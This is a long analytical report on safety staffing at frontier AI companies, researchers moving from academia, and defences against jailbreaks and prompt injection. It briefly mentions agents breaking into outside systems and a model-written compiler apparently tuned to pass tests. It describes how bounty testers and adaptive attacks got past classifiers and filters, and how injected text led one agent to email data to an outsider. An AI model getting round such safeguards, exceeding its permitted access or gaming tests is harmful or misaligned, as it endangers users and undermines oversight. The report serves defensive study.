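| Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | December 2024 | 11 | Team members | The Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | September 2025 | About 15 | Researchers on the team | Fortune |
| Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team | 2025 | 10 | Named members | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 30 | Full-time technical safety researchers | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
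| xAI | July 2025 | 4 | Three safety engineers and one person on product safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai | 2026 | At least 10 | Technical staff at its Safety Center | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | March 2026 | About 373 | Full-time safety staff, undefined | Olson |
| Whole field | 2025 | About 600 | Technical safety FTEs, including universities and non-profits | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |

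### Who counts as safety staff?

The share of OpenAI's employees who work on safety depends mostly on how safety work is defined. The company had roughly 4,500 employees in early 2026. The 15 technical researchers in the LessWrong post would be 0.3% of them, or 0.6% with the 10 governance staff the post lists separately. Kolter's figure of 200 would be 4.4%, about 13 times the share for technical researchers alone.

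The dates differ by up to about a year, but hiring can't plausibly explain most of this gap. Kokotajlo's estimate of 16 in 2024 was close to the post's 15, and both were for researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI. Kolter also included people who protect the products OpenAI already sells and people who investigate misuse.

The number of safeguards and red-teaming staff is more than 15 and probably less than 200. The lower figure would leave out most of the engineers who build classifiers, while the higher one includes people who work on alignment and model policy. Some of that work also helps prevent misuse, since alignment training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Kolter's breakdown doesn't give numbers for each team, so how many people to subtract from the 200 is a guess. If a quarter of them worked on alignment and model policy, 150 people would remain, or 3.3%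 of staff.

Enforcement raises a similar problem at Anthropic. The company's definition of safeguards work includes an analyst who investigates fraud, but an academic counting robustness researchers would leave that person out. Security staff who protect models from theft are another borderline group. At Anthropic they were 5.2% of employees in 2025, more than the share Olson estimated for all safety staff at the four companies. Including them could therefore more than double the share of a company's employees counted as safety staff.

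The definition can change which company has the most safety staff. The LessWrong post counts 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. On the broader count, OpenAI comes first with 200 people, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. A ranking of companies by safety staff is therefore not very useful unless it uses the same definition for each company.

### More people, but not necessarily a larger share

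The evidence of growth is fairly good for Anthropic. In 2023 the company was only starting to recruit for its Frontier Red Team, which had about 15 people two years later. It also created a safeguards research team and advertised dozens of jobs in preventing misuse. The advertisements don't prove that Anthropic filled the jobs, but together with the team counts they make growth very likely.

OpenAI's growth is harder to judge because there is no earlier count to compare with Kolter's 200. The company lost many long-term safety researchers in 2024 and has since recruited for newer teams. The apparent jump from Kokotajlo's 16 to Kolter's 200 comes from the two men counting different people. The number of people doing this work at xAI probably fell.

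The LessWrong author's estimate of technical staff across the whole field doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, partly because the later estimate included organisations that the earlier one had missed. The author's model gives growth of 21% a year, but it counts each organisation at its current size from the year it was founded. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from its founding in 2010. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low.

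A team's growth in headcount doesn't show whether it grew as a share of its company, because the companies also grew very fast. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 during 2023. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which takes both totals from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the company filed before selling shares to the public. These totals cover all employees and don't count safety staff separately.

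The Frontier Red Team had 11 members at the end of 2024, about 1.2% of Anthropic's staff. To keep the same share, it would have needed 62 members by September 2026. The latest count, from September 2025, is about 15. The team may have grown a lot since then, but it would have had to quadruple in a year to reach 62.

Anthropic's origins also suggest that the share of staff working on safety has fallen. Nolan writes that the company had a safety team before it had a product, and that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Not all of them necessarily had safety jobs, but much more than 3% of the staff probably worked on safety. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

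Anthropic's plan in November 2026 to move more than 100 engineers to safety would partly reverse this. A hundred people are 1.9% of a workforce of 5,300, so the move could noticeably raise the share, depending on what work the engineers do and how long they stay.

In March 2026, OpenAI reportedly planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year. If its safety staff stayed at Kolter's figure of 200, their share of the workforce would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. To keep the share at 4.4%, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff, or 156 more. Nothing public shows whether it has hired them.

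Safety's share of staff can fall even if safety teams grow as fast as research teams, because many of the new employees sell AI or help customers use it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that over a year such jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If OpenAI hired 1,000 salespeople and nobody else, its safety share would drop from 4.4% to 3.6%, but its ratio of safety staff to researchers would stay the same.

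The ratio of safety staff to people making models more capable would be a better measure, but no one can calculate it from the available figures. One reader of the LessWrong post estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than the post's 21% for technical safety. Given the problems with the 21% figure, this is only weak evidence that safety is falling behind.

The evidence supports growth in the number of safety staff, at least at Anthropic and in the field as a whole, but not in their share of company headcount. At Anthropic, that share has more likely fallen than risen.

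### Work that headcounts miss

Employee counts leave out many of the people who attack AI models. Meta hired 350 red-teamers for a single effort in July 2023, and hundreds of outsiders took part in Anthropic's public challenge in 2025. These people may work for only a few days, but they can far outnumber permanent staff.

Headcounts also understate effort because AI systems now do some of the red-teaming. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. That ratio covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much help the safety teams get. The paper also found that people's attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A red team with many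 agents can try more attacks, but someone still has to decide which results matter.

Safety teams also need a lot of computing power. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times the $3.2 billion it spent on personnel, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power it was promised. So a small team with enough computing power may achieve more than a large team without it.

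## Which academic researchers joined the companies, and why?

Some of the people who joined these companies were already well known for breaking AI systems. Aleksander Mądry took leave from MIT to run OpenAI's Preparedness team, while Zico Kolter kept his post at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI's board. Nicholas Carlini moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, and at least one younger researcher joined Anthropic before finishing a doctorate. Carlini, who has explained his choice in the most detail, moved mainly because he expected to have the most impact at a company that trains large models.

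### A professor on leave

Mądry was known for his research on adversarial training. At MIT he directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning and helped lead a forum on AI policy. CNBC reported that he was on leave from both roles while at OpenAI.

In December 2023, Mądry told a Senate forum that OpenAI wanted to think about risks from the near term to the longer term, and that its new Preparedness team was leading its work on catastrophic risks (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). Three days later, in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAl* (2023), he said that the benefits of AI were "not pre-ordained" and that OpenAI had to work hard to reach them. In these remarks he explained why OpenAI wanted such a team, but not why he chose to lead it instead of studying the same dangers at MIT.

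Mądry held the job for less than a year. OpenAI moved him to AI reasoning in July 2024, less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Sam Altman with questions about safety. Reuters (2024) reported that Altman called the new work a very important research project and that OpenAI said Mądry would have a bigger role in its research organisation. The company told CNBC he would still work on core AI safety. He later left to start a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a summary of a report in The Verge.

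OpenAI could give Mądry a team and a budget much faster than a university could have, but it could also take them away. A tenured professor can usually keep studying catastrophic risk for as long as the funding lasts.

### A professor on the board

Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, shortly after becoming head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) cited his work on the robustness of classifiers and on automated ways to test it. He told a reporter that bigger systems would need "more and more automated ways to assess their safety" (The Bradford Era, 2024).

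In 2023 Kolter, Carlini and four colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, one of the best-known jailbreak papers. Their program used the internals of freely downloadable models to search automatically for strings of odd-looking text. Adding such a string to a forbidden question made the models answer it, and some of the strings also worked on closed chatbots.

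Kolter sits on the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee rather than running a team at the company. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* said the committee's job was to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. He became its chair in September 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 the committee had four members and the authority to halt a release. Kolter said its remit went well beyond existential dangers to "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that widely used AI raises.

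Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher rather than a robustness professor, joined the same committee in September 2026. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk enough. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

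### Carlini's three options

Carlini had worked in industry since 2018, when he joined Google Brain after his doctorate. He announced in March 2025 that he was leaving Google DeepMind, mainly because it had become harder to get papers approved there (Carlini, 2025, *Career Update*).

He spent several months deciding what to do next. One option was to start a non-profit organisation for security research, for which he had several potential funders and had worked out much of the logistics. He also briefly considered applying for a faculty post at a university. He chose Anthropic for three reasons:

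- He studies the security of large models, and thought that a company training them would let him influence their design before release. This was the most important reason.
- He considered himself better at technical work than at advising other people on theirs. Universities and non-profit organisations needed skills he didn't feel he had.
- He could easily reverse the decision. If Anthropic turned out badly he could leave after two months without harming anyone else, whereas a non-profit or a faculty post would need at least two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or people's time.

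Only the first reason depends on something AI companies have and universities lack. The second is about Carlini's own strengths, so a researcher who was good at supervising students could agree with everything else he wrote and still choose a university. The third is a reason to try a company job, but it doesn't imply that a company is the best place to spend a career.

Carlini committed to Anthropic for only one year because he thought the field was changing too fast for a longer promise. He did not expect artificial general intelligence within two or three years, but he was very uncertain. He wrote that if it began to look possible, he should completely rethink how he was making such decisions.

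He also anticipated the objection that he was leaving one large AI company for another. He had spent more than 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its cofounders to junior researchers. They consistently told him they wanted to make the whole field safer, and they seemed to share his view that companies should publish safety research instead of using it to compete. He still advised readers never to trust a company completely.

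In a footnote, Carlini admitted that he had "received some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He also acknowledged that being able to dictate the terms of his own employment was a huge privilege. He wrote his account before starting the job. It is therefore good evidence of what persuaded one famous researcher, but weak evidence of how much freedom Anthropic gives ordinary recruits.

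### What Carlini did next

Carlini studies "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models", according to MATS's *Nicholas Carlini*. Adversarial machine learning traditionally covers what someone could do to a model. Carlini has continued that work at Anthropic, for example by co-writing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on getting past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. But much of his recent research is about what people could do with a model.

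In a November 2025 essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Carlini predicted a new kind of blackmail. Criminals who break into a computer often encrypt its files and demand a ransom. They could instead have a language model read all the files, find evidence of an affair or a false claim on a CV, and write a threat tailored to that victim.

In February 2026 Carlini described how he had used Claude models working in parallel to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the result and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He thought some design choices were aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem.

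The research on software flaws has more direct consequences for security. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that it was notably better at finding serious vulnerabilities. Claude found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software. Anthropic then worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

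Carlini and his colleagues could publish on release day only because they had used the model before its release. This at least partly supports his first reason for joining. Early access let them warn software maintainers quickly, whereas an academic would have had to start after the release, when attackers could use the model too. But Carlini mainly hoped to influence how models are designed, and his published work doesn't show whether he has.

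Carlini stayed beyond the year he had promised. In June 2026 Axios reported that he was due to meet Commerce Department officials with Logan Graham and Dave Orr, the heads of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Safeguards, during the dispute over export controls on the company's models. He had preferred technical work to advising, but by then he was helping to represent Anthropic to the government. This role may give him more influence than a paper would, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see him as independent.

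### From a doctorate to a company

Javier Rando, who led the 2025 paper *Position*, worked for three frontier developers while still a student. Rando joined Anthropic before finishing a doctorate at ETH Zurich. Rando's CV also lists work for OpenAI's Red Teaming Network from January 2024, and Rando's home page mentions a summer on Meta's generative AI safety team.

Neither page gives a reason for joining Anthropic, but *Position* had described obstacles facing researchers outside the companies, such as the cost of studying poisoned training data. Rando now lists data poisoning in frontier models among the subjects of interest at Anthropic.

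Rando's supervisor, Florian Tramèr, instead moved from a company to a university. Tramèr spent a year at Google Brain after a doctorate at Stanford and then became a professor at ETH Zurich, according to Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*. Tramèr's CV lists nine current members of the group and marks only Rando as having gone to Anthropic. The group has continued since Rando left, but one group is too small a sample to measure how often students leave.

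Some recruits with doctorates had not specialised in attacks. Mrinank Sharma, the first leader of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, spent the early part of an Oxford doctorate modelling how well public health measures worked against COVID-19. Graham's research had been on causality. Anthropic evidently thought that strong researchers could learn about attacks after they joined.

Some people have worked for several developers. Fort, a physicist who studies the security of language models, worked on alignment at Anthropic, led the language model team at Stability AI and was at Google DeepMind by March 2025. His departure from Anthropic went against the general trend. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites the venture capital firm SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that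 the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. These figures cover engineers in general, and the appeal of a fast-growing company with a popular product probably explains some of the difference.

### Access, influence and pay

Access is the hardest of these advantages to get without joining a company. Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate OpenAI's safety, but Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot programme that followed in November 2026 appeared much more restrictive. If even invited assessors see less than employees do, a robustness researcher who needs to study an unreleased model has a strong reason to apply for a job. Employees can also use computing power that few university departments could afford.

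The argument about influence also appeals to people from other fields. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, agreed to join OpenAI in July 2026. He called AI safety the most important issue of our time and thought the best place to work on it was inside a company that builds AI (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). People who take company jobs are likely to believe this, and researchers who stayed at universities because they doubted it had less reason to explain their choice publicly.

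Pay is another incentive. Recent advertisements offer far more than universities usually pay professors.

| Company | Advertised job | Annual salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | $555,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Agent Safety | $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity |
| Anthropic | Red Team Engineer, Safeguards | $320,000 to $405,000 |
| Anthropic | Staff Red Team Specialist, Safeguards | $275,000 to $355,000 |
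| Anthropic | Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives | $245,000 to $285,000 |

Much of this money is available to people without a doctorate. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Applicants need to have jailbroken models, tested software security and published some of their findings, for instance as bug bounty reports. Adversarial machine learning is only a preferred qualification. The job is much like the specialist role Anthropic advertised in 2025, but the salary range starts $45,000 higher.

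Famous researchers can earn much more. Nolan reports that some top AI researchers at OpenAI make over $10 million a year, though that figure isn't specific to safety. Companies also use contracts to keep people. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some researchers their normal salary for six to twelve months after they leave, if they don't join a rival. A year away is a setback even on full pay for someone who studies models that change every few months.

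Carlini didn't mention money among his reasons, but people rarely do in public, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't matter. He was already at Google, though, and pay more plausibly explains choosing a company over a university than choosing Anthropic over Google DeepMind.

### Lost independence and lost teachers

Unlike a professor, an employee who shows that a company's safeguards are weak needs that company's permission to keep working. OpenAI said the three researchers who left in October 2026 had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI's account gives no reason to think the company was punishing criticism, but the company both sets the rules and decides who has broken them.

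Smaller habits can affect independence too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his move to help design Claude's character. He wrote in a personal capacity but showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing. Readers of a safety researcher's views on a company would like to know that the company had no chance to soften them, though such checks are ordinary courtesy in most jobs and Carlsmith doesn't report any changes.

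The effect on teaching depends on who leaves. If Tramèr had stayed at Google Brain, the students in the Zurich group would have needed another supervisor. Carlini had no university students, and by his own account he was a better researcher than adviser. He mentors newcomers through the MATS programme, which helps a few people get started but can't replace years of supervision by a professor who also teaches courses and examines theses. When a student such as Rando joins a company, the university may lose a future professor, although some researchers return, as Tramèr did.

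### Conflicts of interest

Kolter's arrangement avoids most of these losses. He still runs a university department, so he could leave OpenAI's board without losing his career. That should make it easier for him to tell OpenAI's managers that a model isn't ready. The arrangement also lets OpenAI consult someone who knows from experience how easily defences fail.

But Kolter's jobs can conflict. His web page lists him as a department head, chair of OpenAI's safety committee, a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch, and cofounder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, which works on AI security. If OpenAI's committee demanded more outside testing before a release, companies like Gray Swan could win the work. Members of his department may also want to publish research that embarrasses OpenAI, or to work with its competitors, and a junior colleague might hesitate to do either even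 if Kolter never interfered.

None of this shows that he has acted improperly, and he discloses the roles. But it's unclear from the web page whether he recuses himself from decisions that could affect his other employers.

OpenAI has dealt with a different conflict of interest on the same committee. Altman announced in 2024 that he would lead it, which would have put the chief executive in charge of checking his own launches. He left the committee when Kolter became chair, seemingly because of concerns about conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI stressed at the time that it was committed to improving how it releases safe models. Replacing an executive with a professor was a clear improvement, but Kolter's outside business interests raise a separate problem.

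OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026. Kolter had not commented publicly by September, and OpenAI didn't answer when TechCrunch asked for his view of its approach to safety, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. Board members often have to keep discussions confidential, so his silence isn't evidence that he approved of what happened. But a professor without a board seat could have criticised the company freely, and Kolter is one of the people best qualified to do so.

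Christiano tried to deal with this problem in advance by writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, a respected academic's presence on the committee should not count as evidence that OpenAI's models are safe.

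## What defences did the teams build, and how well do they hold?

Safeguards teams' defences stop most attacks, but skilled testers with enough time and information have usually found a way through. Anthropic has published the most detail, mainly about its classifiers for questions on weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described defences against prompt injection.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

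Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in January 2025, screen users' questions to Claude and its answers. As Sharma and colleagues explain, staff start by writing a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers would block too many harmless questions.

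A language model not trained to refuse then writes many questions in these categories, with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translates and rewords the examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses a model to generate new attacks. It also adds harmless questions from outside contractors. Because most of the examples are artificial, staff can respond to a new danger by changing the list and generating more examples, without waiting to collect real attacks.

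Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material: an input classifier that checks the user's question and an output classifier that checks Claude's answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. Claude can therefore start answering at once, but the user keeps any text that appeared before the stop.

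### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' reports of their own hours, so it may be too high.

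None of the 113 jailbreak reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but a bug in the surrounding software had shown participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier correctly flagged an answer.

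The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it useless as a product. A filter that strict ought to be hard to get past, so this result is weak evidence about a version that customers would accept.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the participants' prompts to find out which protection mattered most. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no protection and 14% against one trained to refuse, so refusal training made little difference to these attackers. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model usually gave no harmful answer, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers.

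Partial success may not be enough for an attacker. In the paper's example, making a weapon takes *N* steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one. The chance of getting detailed answers about all of them is 0.6^*N*, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Sharma and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since it assumes that success at one step doesn't affect success at the next. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, which by definition works on nearly every question.

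### A version that customers could use

Anthropic then trained classifiers to block questions about chemical weapons. These needed less computation than the earlier ones and used a longer list of permitted content. Anthropic reports testing them on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude.

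People had more success than the machine-generated prompts. In the public challenge of February 2025, the classifiers held for five days, but four participants got the model to answer all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak, and that another had come close. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

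In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found. But the time limit made the challenge harder, since a real attacker can take longer than a week.

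### Cheaper classifiers that read both sides

The original output classifier checked only Claude's answer, so it could miss answers that looked harmless by themselves but were dangerous in light of the question. In Constitutional Classifiers++, the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two original classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. This change more than halved the rate of serious failures, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

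To reduce the computation needed, they had a lightweight classifier check everything and send only suspicious conversations to a better one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check, because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the final system, the first check is a probe, which reuses calculations that Claude has already made while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

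The probe was harder to train than to run because each training example has one label for the whole conversation. An answer that turns dangerous halfway through could therefore train the probe to flag the harmless first half as well. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, then weighted the training towards the places where the average most strongly indicated harm. This also heavily penalised confident false alarms.

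The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The pair outperforms two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the versions. A serious failure is a jailbreak that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

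| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Serious failures per million attack queries | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new classifiers add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The improvement in false refusals is less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own copy of the earlier design. Against that baseline, false refusals fell by about a third, and adding the probe raised them slightly.

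The final system had one serious failure in about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours of red-teaming. At the earlier design's failure rate, the same number of queries would have produced about four, so some of the improvement may be luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Bounty participants hadn't found one for the two-stage system either, but experts working outside the bounty did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak may therefore only mean that nobody with enough skill, tools and time has tried.

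Even a jailbreak that works may make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using a test of advanced science questions, its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A defence that forces attackers to use methods like these still has some value. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

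### Ranking instructions by source

Classifiers that look for dangerous subjects would miss an email telling the bookshop's assistant to forward the shop's customer list. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are vulnerable because they often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. OpenAI tried to solve this by training models to give more weight to some people's instructions than to others'. Two of the paper's authors, Lilian Weng and then Johannes Heidecke, led OpenAI's Safety Systems group.

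Their ranking puts the instructions of whoever set up the chatbot first, then the user's, then text from web pages and other tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher ones. If a bookshop owner sets up a chatbot to recommend novels, the chatbot should reply in Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to act as a tax adviser. It should also ignore instructions hidden in a review about which edition to recommend.

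To teach a model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across messages of different rank and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. This rule is simple, but it would inconvenience a user who wants an assistant to follow an online recipe.

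This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust in all the main tests, by up to 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks also improved by over 30%, even though the training had not included them. But the model became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still work.

OpenAI returned to the problem in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), generating new attacks against GPT-5-Mini while training it. The model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. This is a substantial gain, but the remaining failures matter because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success.

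### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, thinks more training can't solve it, because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recommends a defence that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, designed CaMeL to stop untrusted text from determining an assistant's actions. Schmidt Sciences, which funds Tramèr's work, quotes him as saying that the attack occurs in "completely static data", such as a shared document.

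Suppose the bookshop's owner asks an assistant to find a supplier's address in the latest email and send the supplier a reminder. CaMeL divides the work as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the owner's request, but not the email, and writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and picks out the address. It has no access to tools, so it can't send anything itself.
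3. The software that runs the program keeps a record that the address came from an email. Before sending the reminder, it checks the owner's rules about who may receive messages, and it can ask the owner to approve an unfamiliar address.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so CaMeL also needs the record and the rules. Willison's 2023 proposal also used two separate models but lacked this tracking, a gap the CaMeL researchers pointed out.

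According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for AI assistants, and performed comparably on normal tasks. But someone has to write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date, and users who are constantly asked for approval may start approving everything.

CaMeL controls what an assistant does better than what it writes. If a review contains a hidden instruction to praise a product's deluxe edition, the quarantined model may include that praise in its summary, and a rule about who may receive emails won't stop it.

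The protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected each of three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent included untrusted text in a request to another, which treated the whole request as trusted. The second agent then emailed the summary to an outsider as well as the colleague.

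The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and untrusted data separately. In their tests on groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and never with the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### Why tests against known attacks mislead

A low success rate for attackers may only mean that the test used weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and bypassed all of them, including Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,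 ETH Zurich and several other organisations.

Designers of these defences had mostly tested them on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. A designer can easily end up with a defence that blocks those old attacks and few others. A real attacker studies the defence and looks for something it misses. One defence let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed test, but 96% once the researchers adapted their attacks to it. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini had shown a similar but smaller gap.

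Image researchers had learned this lesson years earlier. Nasr and colleagues judge that tests of language model defences had become worse than tests of image model defences were a decade ago. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. In a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case.

The twelve defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers, OpenAI's instruction ranking or CaMeL, so the paper doesn't show how well they would have held. Most of the filters it tested were much smaller models than Anthropic's classifiers. The researchers also gave themselves plenty of computing power and could often see a filter's scores, whereas someone attacking Claude this persistently might lose their account. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

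*The Attacker Moves Second* is a good reason to trust some of the earlier figures less than others. Anthropic's 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of prompts, so its public challenge, in which people could adapt their attacks, is better evidence. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini reached the top of an internal prompt injection test, but that test was also fixed. Their human red-teaming and their use of new attacks during training are more reassuring. Milad Nasr, who is first author on *The Attacker Moves Second*, also worked on their project.

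### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, gave Anthropic's classifiers a harder test than the bounties had. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave them early versions of the classifiers, unprotected models, internal documents on the design and its known weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores. The testers and Anthropic's staff were in touch daily at critical times.

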